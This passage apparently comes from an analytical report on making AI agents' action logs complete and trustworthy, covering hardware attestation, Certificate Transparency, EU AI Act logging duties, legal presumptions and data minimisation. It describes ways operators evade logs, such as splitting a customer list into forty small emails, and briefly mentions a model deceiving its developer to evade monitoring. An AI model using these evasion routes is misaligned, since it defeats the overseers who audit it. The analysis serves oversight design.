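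1. When the program loads, the TEE computes a fingerprint of its code, called the measurement.
2. The program receives an input x and produces an output r.
3. It asks the TEE for a signed statement that contains the measurement and the fingerprint H(x, r).
4. The outsider checks that the signature leads back to the hardware maker or cloud provider, that the measurement matches the published source code, and that H(x, r) matches the input and output in hand.

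If all the checks pass, that code produced that output from that input. Jin and colleagues modified the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100, and the checks detected every change. The protected version took 25% to 38% longer to run the filter and produce replies. It also needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, where an ordinary one at $0.0104 would have been enough.

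The same method could verify a recorder. If an operator runs its mail gateway in a TEE and publishes the source code, an auditor can confirm that the gateway writes an entry before it sends each message. If the mail password also exists only inside the TEE, where the operator's staff cannot see it, the first of Rhodes and Kang's conditions holds against the operator too, at least for that mail account, even though the gateway sits in the operator's building. The entries would still have to reach an outsider quickly, because the operator can switch the machine off or restore an old disk.

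This is an improvement on an ordinary gateway, but attestation shows only what ran inside one protected area. The operator can open a second mail account, give its password to an ordinary copy of the agent, and run that copy on another machine. The first machine's attestations would all remain true, but they would not cover the second machine.

### Attested systems for agents

The recent systems that attest agents differ in whom they distrust, which largely determines what they offer on completeness.

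*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the system that comes closest to an attested recorder that an agent cannot avoid. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine, at the lowest of three privilege levels. A more privileged component intercepts their tool calls and messages, checks them against a policy, and records the actions in a tamper-evident log. The adversary is the cloud company, which may control the host machine, its network and its storage. A firm that rents servers therefore gets a log that the cloud company cannot edit without detection. The guarantee does not cover agents that the firm runs outside the virtual machine, and Omega does not defend against a cloud company that denies service.

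Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, distrusts the operator, whose own software writes the action records. An aircraft's flight recorder is more credible than such records because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Sokolov therefore ties each recorded outcome to a signed hardware report on the machine's state, along with a fresh random number from the checker.

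In a small experiment, the checker accepted a good report. It marked a report as contested when the measurement standing in for the model changed, and marked an old report as expired when Sokolov replayed it. It also rejected a false outcome attached to a genuine report. Sokolov used software that imitates the security chip, so the experiment tested the protocol and not the hardware. The method lets an auditor trace a recorded outcome back to the machine that produced it, but an auditor looking for an omitted action has no recorded outcome to start from.

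Two papers from November 2026 propose attesting other things. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions just before the agent runs, and refusing to run it if anything differs. These checks happen in a simulation and do not cover agents that the request reaches later in another office or organisation, so an operator could pass the check with one agent and have it hand the awkward part of the task to another. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was permitted to do. AEGIS also looks for patterns across agents in the same cluster. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it still depends on the actions that AEGIS observes.

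Unlike the other systems, Jin and colleagues' system has a user who can demand the proof. A developer can always run a second agent without the filter, but a user who trusts only replies with a valid attestation will disregard that agent's output.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already apply this principle to the certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority is a company that vouches for a site's identity by signing its certificate, and browsers trust dozens of them. In 2011 an intruder at one, DigiNotar, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Google had no way of knowing that the certificate existed. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed in response to this kind of failure, works as follows:

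1. A site's owner asks a certificate authority for a certificate.
2. The authority sends a preliminary version, which browsers will not accept, to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it within a fixed time, commonly 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the promises into the final certificate and signs it.
5. A visitor's browser checks the promises and shows a warning page if there are too few.
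6. The owners of websites watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

Chrome has required this of all newly issued, publicly trusted certificates since 2018. Under its 2022 rule, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs promises from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. At least two organisations must run those logs. Apple's software has a similar rule, and desktop Firefox added one in 2025.

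In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued as an internal test without asking Google. The certificate was of a premium type that Google already expected authorities to log for use in Chrome. Symantec at first reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found more within minutes by searching the logs, and Symantec looked again and counted a further 164 for real sites and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

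The rule guarantees only that when a browser enforcing it accepts a publicly trusted certificate, the certificate has signed promises of publication from enough logs. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, and software that does not check for these promises, including many mail servers and apps, will accept it. Browsers also exempt private authorities that a company installs on its own computers. A log's operator may also fail to publish a certificate as promised, and someone has to request an inclusion proof to discover this. The logs therefore do not contain every certificate ever issued, but the rule makes an unlogged one nearly useless for impersonating a website to most people.

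That was enough because a certificate has no effect until someone else's browser accepts it. A few browser makers could impose the rule on every authority, and they lost little by doing so. The browser also doesn't need to check who asked for a certificate or why, because the rule applies to every certificate.

### A bank that refuses unregistered payments

A bank could treat agents' payments in the same way. Suppose a company's agent has to pay a supplier $8,400. The harness first registers a statement listing the account, payee, amount and invoice fingerprint with an outside transparency log, and gets a signed receipt. It then sends the payment order and the receipt to the bank. The bank pays only if the receipt is valid, so the supplier doesn't get paid if the operator leaves the payment out of the log.

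The bank would have to check more than the log's signature. It must compare the amount and payee in the order with those registered, or the operator could register a payment of $84 and send an order for $8,400. It must remember which receipts it has seen, or one registration could cover two identical payments. It must also accept receipts only from logs on its own list, as browsers do, because an operator could otherwise set up its own log to issue them. SCITT-type services already return suitable receipts.

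The bank keeps its own record of every payment, so an auditor who can get the statements could find the missing $8,400 by reconciliation. Refusing unlogged payments adds three things. The operator has to commit to an entry before the money moves, an auditor can read the entry without the bank's help, and the entry can include details the bank never sees, such as which agent acted and under which policy. The bank cannot check those details, so an operator can register a bribe as office furniture and still get a valid receipt.

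The easiest way for an operator to avoid logging an agent's payment is to make it look like a person's. The operator gives the agent an employee's login for the bank's website, and the bank sees an employee paying a bill. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem by requiring promises for every certificate, so the bank would do best to require a receipt for every payment from the account, whoever makes it. The agent's payment would then be in the log, though perhaps under the employee's name. This would show that the log includes every payment from the account, but not that it includes every action the agent took.

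The operator could also move its money to a bank with no such rule. There are far more banks than browser makers, and a bank that rejects payments risks losing the customer to a competitor. A card network or national payment system could impose the rule on all its members at once, which is closer to what the browser makers did, and a legal duty could do the same.

For many other actions, nobody outside the operator is in a position to refuse:

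| Unlogged action | Who could refuse it | Would refusal work? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier from the company's account | The bank | Yes, if it demands a receipt for every payment |
| Emailing the customer list to an outside address | The recipient's mail server | Only if mail servers began to demand receipts |
| Reading the payroll table | The company's own database | No, if the company controls the database |
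| Deleting a folder on the company's server | The company's own file system | No, because the company controls it |

Email has an outside recipient who could demand a receipt, but that recipient may not want to. A business partner could configure its mail server to reject messages from the company's agents unless they carry receipts, but whoever received the customer list from an agent may have wanted it and had no reason to reject it. Reading is even harder to control, because if an agent summarises the payroll table for a manager inside the company, no outsider is involved who could ask for proof.

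## The case for legal duties and penalties for missing records

Where no outsider can refuse an unlogged action, a legislature can still require the operator to record the action, send inspectors to check for the record, and penalize the operator if it is missing.

The argument for legal duties and penalties starts from the burden of proof. An auditor who follows Zhao and colleagues' method may stop at "undecidable", but a court has to rule for one side. If the record that would settle the case is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses, and that is normally the person harmed. Supporters of legal duties want the operator to lose instead, at least if it should have kept the record.

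### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that handles a firm's ordinary email is usually in neither group. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. An agent's operator is normally the deployer, and is also the provider if it built the agent for its own use.

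| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

*Article 12*, the European Commission's official text of the record-keeping rule, requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The system must be able to record events that help people identify risks, monitor it after sale and oversee its use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant, which leaves room for omission by scope.

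The retention duties in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the provision, and the European Commission's *Article 26* cover logs that the system has generated. If the harness never wrote an entry for an email, the operator has no entry to keep. The operator may still have broken another duty, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which may forbid switching off the recorder. If the instructions let the deployer choose what to log, the omission does not clearly breach any of these duties.

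None of the three articles requires tamper-evidence, a test of completeness or a second writer. Zhao and colleagues add that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, written by the maker of a logging tool, argues that the Act really calls for records that a stranger can verify, with no undisclosed omissions. That rule would be sensible, but the Act does not contain it. The numbered receipts that the paper proposes also cannot reveal an action that was never given a number.

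Compliance checks can have the same weakness as the logs. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for breaches of the Act in questionnaires that organisations fill in about their own systems. The tool found every case in a small test set where the stated retention period was under six months, but an organisation that described its logging falsely would pass.

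### Dates and unfinished standards

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private firm that introduces a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore run it without these duties until it significantly changes the agent's design. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long.

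Technical standards could make the duties more specific. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, but their logging standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment only in May 2026. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), includes a clause on log protection and rules for deciding which events to log. It also refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that covers common logging capabilities and an information model, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished.

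The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards can carry a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a provider following such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a logging standard had no test of completeness, a provider following it would therefore get this presumption even if only the operator wrote the log.

### Reports of serious incidents

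A company must send out its incident reports, so an outsider then holds the record. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

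The amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 73, so it is doubtful that anyone owes such a report before December 2027. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate reporting duty (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

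All these deadlines start when a firm becomes aware of an incident, which creates an incentive to keep poor logs. With a poor log, a firm may learn of an incident only when somebody complains, rather than the same day, and its deadline then starts later.

California and New York have also passed incident-reporting laws, but these apply to developers of the most powerful models, not to operators of ordinary agents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers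 72 hours to report. Neither law requires a log of every action an agent takes.

The fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are small for the companies they cover. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

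### Staff and inspectors

Omission usually needs people, such as an engineer who edits the harness or a manager who approves the change. Suppose that five employees know of an omission and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 gives none of these protections to an engineer who maintains a bank's email agent. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects many employees who report breaches.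 In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Inspectors can look for missing records by starting from evidence outside the log, as financial auditors do when they test completeness. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems directly, carry out such inspections. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy data in any medium, question staff and seal records during the inspection. The Office can also order a company to retain data and appoint outside auditors who are meant to be independent. If a company refuses an inspection, the Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily income, so a firm that earns €5 million a day could owe up to €250,000 for each day it refuses.

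These powers cover systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. A bank that runs an agent on another company's model answers to a national authority, which has inspection powers under the EU's older product-surveillance law.

An inspector at a bank can compare its AI agent's log with records from the mail server and payment system, and with what the staff remember. But an order to retain data cannot produce an entry that nobody wrote, and inspectors usually arrive only after something has made them suspicious.

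Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in November 2026 for US federal legislation that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside frontier laboratories. Congress has not enacted the plan. An evaluator who watched the agents could make a second record of their actions, but only for the agents the laboratory showed them.

### Adverse inference

A court draws an adverse inference when it concludes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that controlled it. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice kept the stones and returned the empty socket. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. The boy could benefit from this inference because the socket showed that there had been a jewel. The victim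 of an unlogged action needs similar evidence that the action happened, such as an email in the recipient's inbox.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information. It works in steps:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it was in litigation or could anticipate it.
2. It lost the information because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it.
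3. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.
4. If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm.
5. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the court presume that it was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

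Under the third step, an independent record can protect the operator even as it reveals what the operator deleted. If the mail company still holds a full copy of the email, nothing is irretrievably lost, so the operator escapes sanctions under this rule.

The rule is a poor fit for selective omission because of its first two steps. It concerns information that once existed, and a party generally has no duty to create evidence for a future opponent. Even a legal duty to keep logs for some other purpose does not necessarily extend to the litigation, as the rule's drafters noted. The table applies both laws to an email that leaks a customer list. Its last column assumes that the AI Act's duties already apply and that the agent is high-risk.

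| What the operator did | Can a US court presume the worst under Rule 37(e)? | Does the omission breach the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the entry after the victim threatened to sue | Yes, if it intended to deprive the victim of the evidence and no replacement exists | Yes, within the retention period |
| Deleted the entry before it could anticipate a lawsuit | No | Yes, within the retention period |
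| Kept the entry but withheld it | No, because nothing is lost, though other rules punish withholding | Yes, if an authority requested it |
| Never wrote an entry | No | Not the duty to keep logs, but perhaps the duty to follow instructions |
| Excluded email from the log | No | Only if Article 12 covers that kind of event |

US criminal law can cover some omissions that Rule 37(e) does not. A federal statute makes it a crime to falsify a record in order to obstruct an investigation, and in *United States v. Schmeltz* (2011) an appeals court upheld the conviction of a jail officer who had left a colleague's chokehold out of a report. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and the officer had written a report that the omission made false. An operator whose harness wrote nothing has made no false entry, unless it later signs a statement that the log is complete.

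### Presumptions in EU product liability

EU Directive 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, requires the victim to prove less. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption. The claimant must still prove the damage and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it.

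The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything, but the disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. It therefore does not cover a log entry that the harness never wrote.

The directive also requires courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, this includes a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. A missing log can therefore count against a manufacturer even if no log ever existed. However, the presumption would not apply to a product that could log but left a single email out of its record. For most AI systems, the logging requirement also does not begin until December 2027.

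The directive also does not protect many of the people agents may harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A leaked customer list would not usually qualify by itself. The defendant is normally the manufacturer, so a firm that uses another company's agent is not liable under the directive. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law that would have let courts presume fault when a provider or user of a high-risk system refused to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

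### When omission pays

An operator that cares only about money will omit an action when the expected penalty for the exposed act exceeds the expected penalty for silence. In symbols, it omits when:

(c + r)F > c(wF + S)

Here F is the penalty for the act, c is the chance that somebody harmed by the act asks about it, and r is the separate chance that an inspector finds it during a routine reading of the log. w is the chance that the person who asks wins even though the entry is missing, and S is the penalty for the missing entry.

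Suppose that F is €10 million, c is 30% and r is 20%. If the operator logs the act, its expected cost is half of €10 million, or €5 million. If it leaves the act out, the cost depends on the legal rule:

| Legal rule | Chance that the person who asks wins | Penalty for the missing entry | Expected cost of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim must prove everything | 20% | None | €0.6 million |
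| The court presumes the worst, but the operator can rebut it | 90% | None | €2.7 million |
| The same presumption, plus a fine | 90% | €8 million | €5.1 million |

The presumption makes omitting the act more than four times as expensive, but omission still costs the operator less than an honest log. The presumption works only when somebody asks about the act, and omission also removes the risk that a routine inspector would find it. The fine has to be at least €7.7 million to close the gap. Without routine inspections, an honest log would cost only €3 million in expectation, and a fine of €1 million would be enough. Inspecting more operator logs without checking them against anything else therefore gives operators a stronger reason to leave things out.

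If an independent record let routine inspectors discover half of the omissions, and the presumption and the fine applied to those cases too, the necessary fine would fall from €7.7 million to €3.5 million. All these figures are invented, but they illustrate why a law on missing records works better alongside an independent record than as a substitute for one.

The AI Act's own fines can favour silence. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* sets out the ceilings, which for large companies are the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion they come to:

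- €140 million (7%) for a prohibited practice
- €60 million (3%) for breaking a provider's or deployer's duties
- €20 million (1%) for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

Suppose an authority asks this company for its log, and one entry shows a breach that would bring the full €60 million fine. If the company withholds the entry and is found out, it could owe €80 million. Withholding is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 75%. For a prohibited practice, the threshold is 87.5%. Real fines are usually below the ceiling, and authorities may take account of losses the company avoided, so the true thresholds may be lower.

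The European Commission's *Article 101* is stricter with the makers of general-purpose models. It sets the same 3% ceiling on fines for withholding information as for the underlying breach. If the Commission fined the two separately, withholding would no longer reduce a maker's expected fines once the chance of discovery passed 50%.

Penalties for incomplete reports already exist. The robotaxi company Cruise paid fines in 2024 over crash reports that did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

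### Innocent loss

Heavy penalties for missing records could punish operators who have nothing to hide. Software sometimes loses records by accident. SWE-agent dropped rejected replies, and a storage migration lost records in Zhao and colleagues' March case. The drafters of Rule 37(e) required intent because information that a party loses through carelessness may well have favoured that party.

A missing entry should count more against an operator when the log rarely loses entries by accident. Suppose again that the chance of a violation is 10% and that the operator would deliberately omit half of all violations. One shared ledger described earlier lost about 31% of its records when eight processes wrote to it at once. If an operator's log accidentally loses entries at that rate, a missing entry raises the chance of a violation only from 10% to 19%, and a presumption of guilt would usually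 be wrong. If the log accidentally loses one entry in a thousand, a missing entry raises the chance to 98%.

The law therefore has to require reliable recording before it applies a presumption to missing records. Once operators must use recorders that rarely fail, a gap is strong evidence of deliberate omission, and honest operators seldom have one to explain. A legislature could set an acceptable rate of loss in a standard and apply the presumption only when losses exceed it, though an operator could then hide a few deliberate omissions below that rate.

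Proof of diligence can distinguish accidental loss from deliberate omission in many of the remaining cases. If an operator reports a storage failure the same day, before anyone has complained about that day's events, the report is credible for the same reason as an early checkpoint. A safe harbour could protect operators who report a loss within a day, show that their recorder met the standard, and give inspectors access to other systems that may hold traces of the missing actions. An operator that reports the failure only after receiving a complaint would have to rebut the presumption.

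Current law contains parts of this arrangement. Rule 37(e) requires only reasonable steps, and a defendant can rebut the presumptions in the product liability directive. When authorities set a fine under Article 99, they consider whether the operator reported the breach itself, how well it cooperated, what technical measures it had in place, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. But the authority decides how much weight to give these factors, so a careful operator cannot be sure in advance that they will protect it.

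A safe harbour would not stop an operator from deliberately switching off the recorder, letting the agent take a forbidden action, and promptly reporting the gap as an accidental outage. Repeated outages would attract attention, but the operator might need only one. Inspectors would then have to look for traces in systems the operator does not control.

Lawful deletion is harder to deal with. The AI Office can bring a case up to five years after an infringement, but the Act requires operators to keep logs only for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be as short as six months, and data-protection law may call for a shorter one. An operator that deletes its logs in the seventh month may have complied fully, and a court could not then fairly presume that the logs would have counted against it. To apply the presumption to older cases, legislators would first have to extend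 the duty to keep logs.

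## The case against recording everything

An operator that deletes its logs after seven months may be doing what data-protection law requires. Opponents of complete logs support this requirement because they consider a record of everything an agent does to be a hazard in itself. They think operators should record less and delete records sooner, even if nobody can then reconstruct some of the agent's actions.

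The main legal argument against recording everything is data minimisation, a principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the regulation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Accountability is a legitimate purpose, but an operator that relies on it must still justify what it collects.

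### What a complete log would contain

An agent that handles email reads far more than it sends. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that people who write to the agent's user probably don't know that an agent can read their messages. The warning concerns the use of these messages to train models, but a complete log of what the agent read would also contain them.

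Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that activity logs can protect people by making misuse traceable, but can also become "hyper-surveillance". An employer could build profiles of its staff from what they ask the agent to do. If several departments share one language model, its log collects personal data from all of them in one place. An intruder who gets into the log can read that data without breaking into the systems it came from.

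Recording everything can also expose trade secrets, since an agent's prompts may contain prices, contract terms or source code. Attackers can exploit logs too. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* points out that AI agents now read logs and act on them, so a planted entry could steer an agent towards the wrong action.

AEPD advises organisations to log only what they need for traceability and security, replace names with codes, and set expiry dates. For shared components such as the model, it recommends a "no log" or zero-retention policy, under which the component would record each request's origin and type but not its content. Each department could still record the content under its own rules.

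Business customers want this as well, and large model providers offer some of them zero-retention contracts, under which the provider generally stores no prompts or replies once it has answered. A hospital or law firm has good reason to ask for one, because data the provider doesn't store can't be stolen from it. But the contract also removes the kind of copies that Dai and colleagues used to check their ledger. The customer is often the agent's operator, so an operator can have a legitimate reason to eliminate an independent record of its agent's conduct. AEPD's version hinders auditing less, because an auditor could still count the requests the provider received and compare that number with the operator's log.

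Operators don't yet have a settled way to reconcile data minimisation with logging duties. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that joint EU guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act were still to come. In Britain, Malcolm (2026) promised in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the regulator would publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

### Cost and clutter

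Many companies already throw away most of their logs to save money. Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management 2026* (2026) surveyed 450 senior leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $750 million. Nearly half said their organisations discard logs or never collect them, and these organisations exclude an average of 86% of their log data. Respondents estimated their organisations spend nearly $2.5 million a year on logging, and said AI workloads had increased log volume by 93% in twelve months.

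Dynatrace sells log-management software and paid for the survey, so it has an interest in showing that existing tools are inadequate. One of its headline findings is also worded as if every organisation excluded 86%. Still, the respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own wasteful habits.

Another objection to recording everything is that it creates clutter. Dynatrace's *How AI workloads are changing what logs must deliver* reports that teams spend 58% of their analysis time piecing together logs and other monitoring data before they learn anything from it.

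These figures cover logs of every kind, including routine messages that nobody will need. Recording only an agent's consequential actions costs much less. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, an agent producing one event per second would fill about 16 gigabytes in a year. Speed isn't much of an obstacle either. Nian and colleagues report that their Aegis system took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to intercept and check a tool call, while a model typically needs at least a second to reply. Cost can justify dropping debugging output, but it is a poor reason to drop the entry for an email. Investigators can filter irrelevant entries out of a cluttered log, but they can't search for entries that were never recorded.

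### How routine discarding hides selective discarding

Help Net Security notes that the people who decide which logs to drop often work in platform engineering or cost control. The entries may be gone long before anyone discovers a breach. Even an honest operator may therefore be unable to say why a particular entry is missing, so a dishonest one can plausibly claim not to know.

In the earlier example, a missing entry raised the probability of a violation from 10% to 98% because the log rarely lost entries by accident. If the operator routinely discards 86% of entries, a missing entry raises that probability only to about 11%, so an auditor learns almost nothing from the gap.

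An operator can also build the omission into the rule for discarding entries. It might keep every failed email and one in a hundred successful ones, on the grounds that engineers need to see failures. The rule then removes most of the damaging entries automatically. An auditor should find out when the operator adopted the rule and whether it applies to all agents. A rule is far more credible if an outsider has held a copy of it since before the agent started work than if it was changed in the week of the incident.

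### Deciding which actions count

If the log leaves some actions out, somebody has to decide which ones matter. The draft by Emirdag, in which an independent custodian stores the operator's sealed records, requires a record for every "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of the following:

- starts, authorises or confirms a transfer of money or financial instruments
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation
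- reads, changes or sends data that regulation protects
- produces a decision that materially affects a person's rights or interests
- commits a change to an external system that nobody can trivially undo

The criteria for money and protected data are fairly strict, with no minimum amount. The criteria for decisions and external systems depend on what "materially" and "trivially" mean. An agent that deletes a folder of unregulated engineering files from its own company's server arguably meets none of the five criteria, although the deletion could be very important to a court. Emirdag adds that implementers should treat any autonomous action with externally observable consequences as material, which is broader but only a recommendation.

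The larger weakness is that the operator applies the criteria, and the custodian never hears about an action that the operator judged immaterial.

### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a log records the actions that matter. Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions about which the log holds anything at all:

ACR = relevant actions with at least one recorded field / all relevant actions

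Record Fidelity (RF) measures how completely the log describes the actions it covers. Reconstructing an action's outside effect requires certain fields, and RF is the share of those fields that the log contains, averaged over all covered actions. For example, if reconstructing an email takes four fields (sender, recipient, attachment and result), a log that records only the result of every email has an ACR of 100% and an RF of 25%.

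Data minimisation mostly calls for recording less detail about each action. A regulator that objects to logging the text of an email may accept an entry showing that the agent sent one. Privacy is therefore a much stronger reason to remove fields than to leave out whole actions, though an auditor can't tell from a log with too few fields whether the agent followed the rules. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy measures would leave enough detail for an audit.

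Neither ACR nor RF protects against an operator that chooses which actions count as relevant. The deployment context specifies the set of relevant actions, and if that set is empty, both measures are 100% by convention. ACR also can't be calculated from the log alone, because the total includes actions that nobody recorded.

### Forty emails of fifty names

Suppose an operator wants its agent to send a list of 2,000 customers to an outside buyer without leaving a log entry. Its logging policy treats an email as consequential if it contains personal data about more than 50 people. This looks like sensible data minimisation, since it keeps everyday correspondence out of the log.

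The agent splits the list into 40 emails of 50 names each. No email exceeds the limit, so the harness records none of them. The same day, the agent takes 20 other actions that the policy covers, and the harness records them all.

| What the agent does and who sets the scope | Relevant actions | Recorded | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one email with 2,000 names, under the operator's policy | 21 | 20 | 95% |
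| Sends forty emails with 50 names each, under the operator's policy | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Sends the same forty emails, under a rule with no minimum | 60 | 20 | 33% |

Splitting the list raises the operator's score from 95% to 100%. An outside mail provider's records would still show forty deliveries, but the operator could reply that the policy never required entries for them. Under Emirdag's criterion for protected data, each delivery would need a record. To leave them out, the operator would have to misclassify the list, perhaps as test data, and the custodian would then receive nothing to query.

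### Recording an action without its content

Supporters of complete logs reply that an entry can show that an action occurred without revealing its content. The operator can encrypt the content, as services do with Sello's receipts, or replace it with a fingerprint. In Emirdag's draft, a "redaction receipt" lists the field the operator removed and the SHA-256 fingerprint of its original value.

A fingerprint does not hide content that is easy to guess. A Spanish phone number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and a single graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 fingerprints per second. Anyone who holds the log could try every number and see which one matches. Payment amounts are just as weak, and so are names that appear on a known list. Emirdag's draft does not require the usual remedy, a long random value called a salt, which the operator combines with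 the content before hashing:

fingerprint = H(salt, phone number)

Without the salt, guessing an entry's content is hopeless. But an operator that wants to keep an entry unreadable can claim to have lost the salt. Deleting an encryption key also makes an entry unreadable, and it is a convenient way to honour a customer's erasure request because the chain still verifies afterwards. An operator could use such a request as an excuse to destroy the key to an embarrassing entry. Giving an outsider a copy of the keys would prevent this, but it would also give attackers another target.

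Emirdag notes that even when log entries have no readable content, the agent's identity, the times and the sequence numbers are enough to infer how busy the agent is and when.

Fingerprints may also fall under the GDPR. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) describes draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, under which the same data can be personal for whoever holds the key and anonymous for everyone else. But if data is personal for the operator, it is also personal for a company that processes it on the operator's instructions. A custodian working as the operator's contractor would therefore hold personal data it cannot read, while an independent custodian might not.

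Hashing removes a respectable excuse for leaving an action out, but an operator without an excuse can still leave it out.

### Letting an outsider set the scope

A regulator, customer or standards body could write the list of consequential actions before the agent starts work, so that the operator couldn't choose a limit of 50 names to suit itself. The outsider could also count a month's emails to the same recipient as one disclosure, so forty emails of 50 names each would be a disclosure of 2,000. US financial regulation offers a precedent. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime for a customer to split a deposit to avoid the report.

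But if an outsider lists in January which actions must be logged, the list won't include a tool that the agent gets in June. The outsider could instead require entries for everything except approved exclusions, which would cover new tools but make the log larger. The operator would still decide which category each action belongs to, and could send the forty emails to forty different addresses that all belong to the buyer. An outsider can set the rule in advance but needs separate evidence to check how the operator applied it.

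### Samples the operator does not draw

Companies already sample their logs to save money, but they choose the sample themselves. Random sampling could replace full retention if an outsider made the draw in the following order:

1. The operator seals every entry and sends a checkpoint with the number of entries to a log witness.
2. The outsider then publishes a random number.
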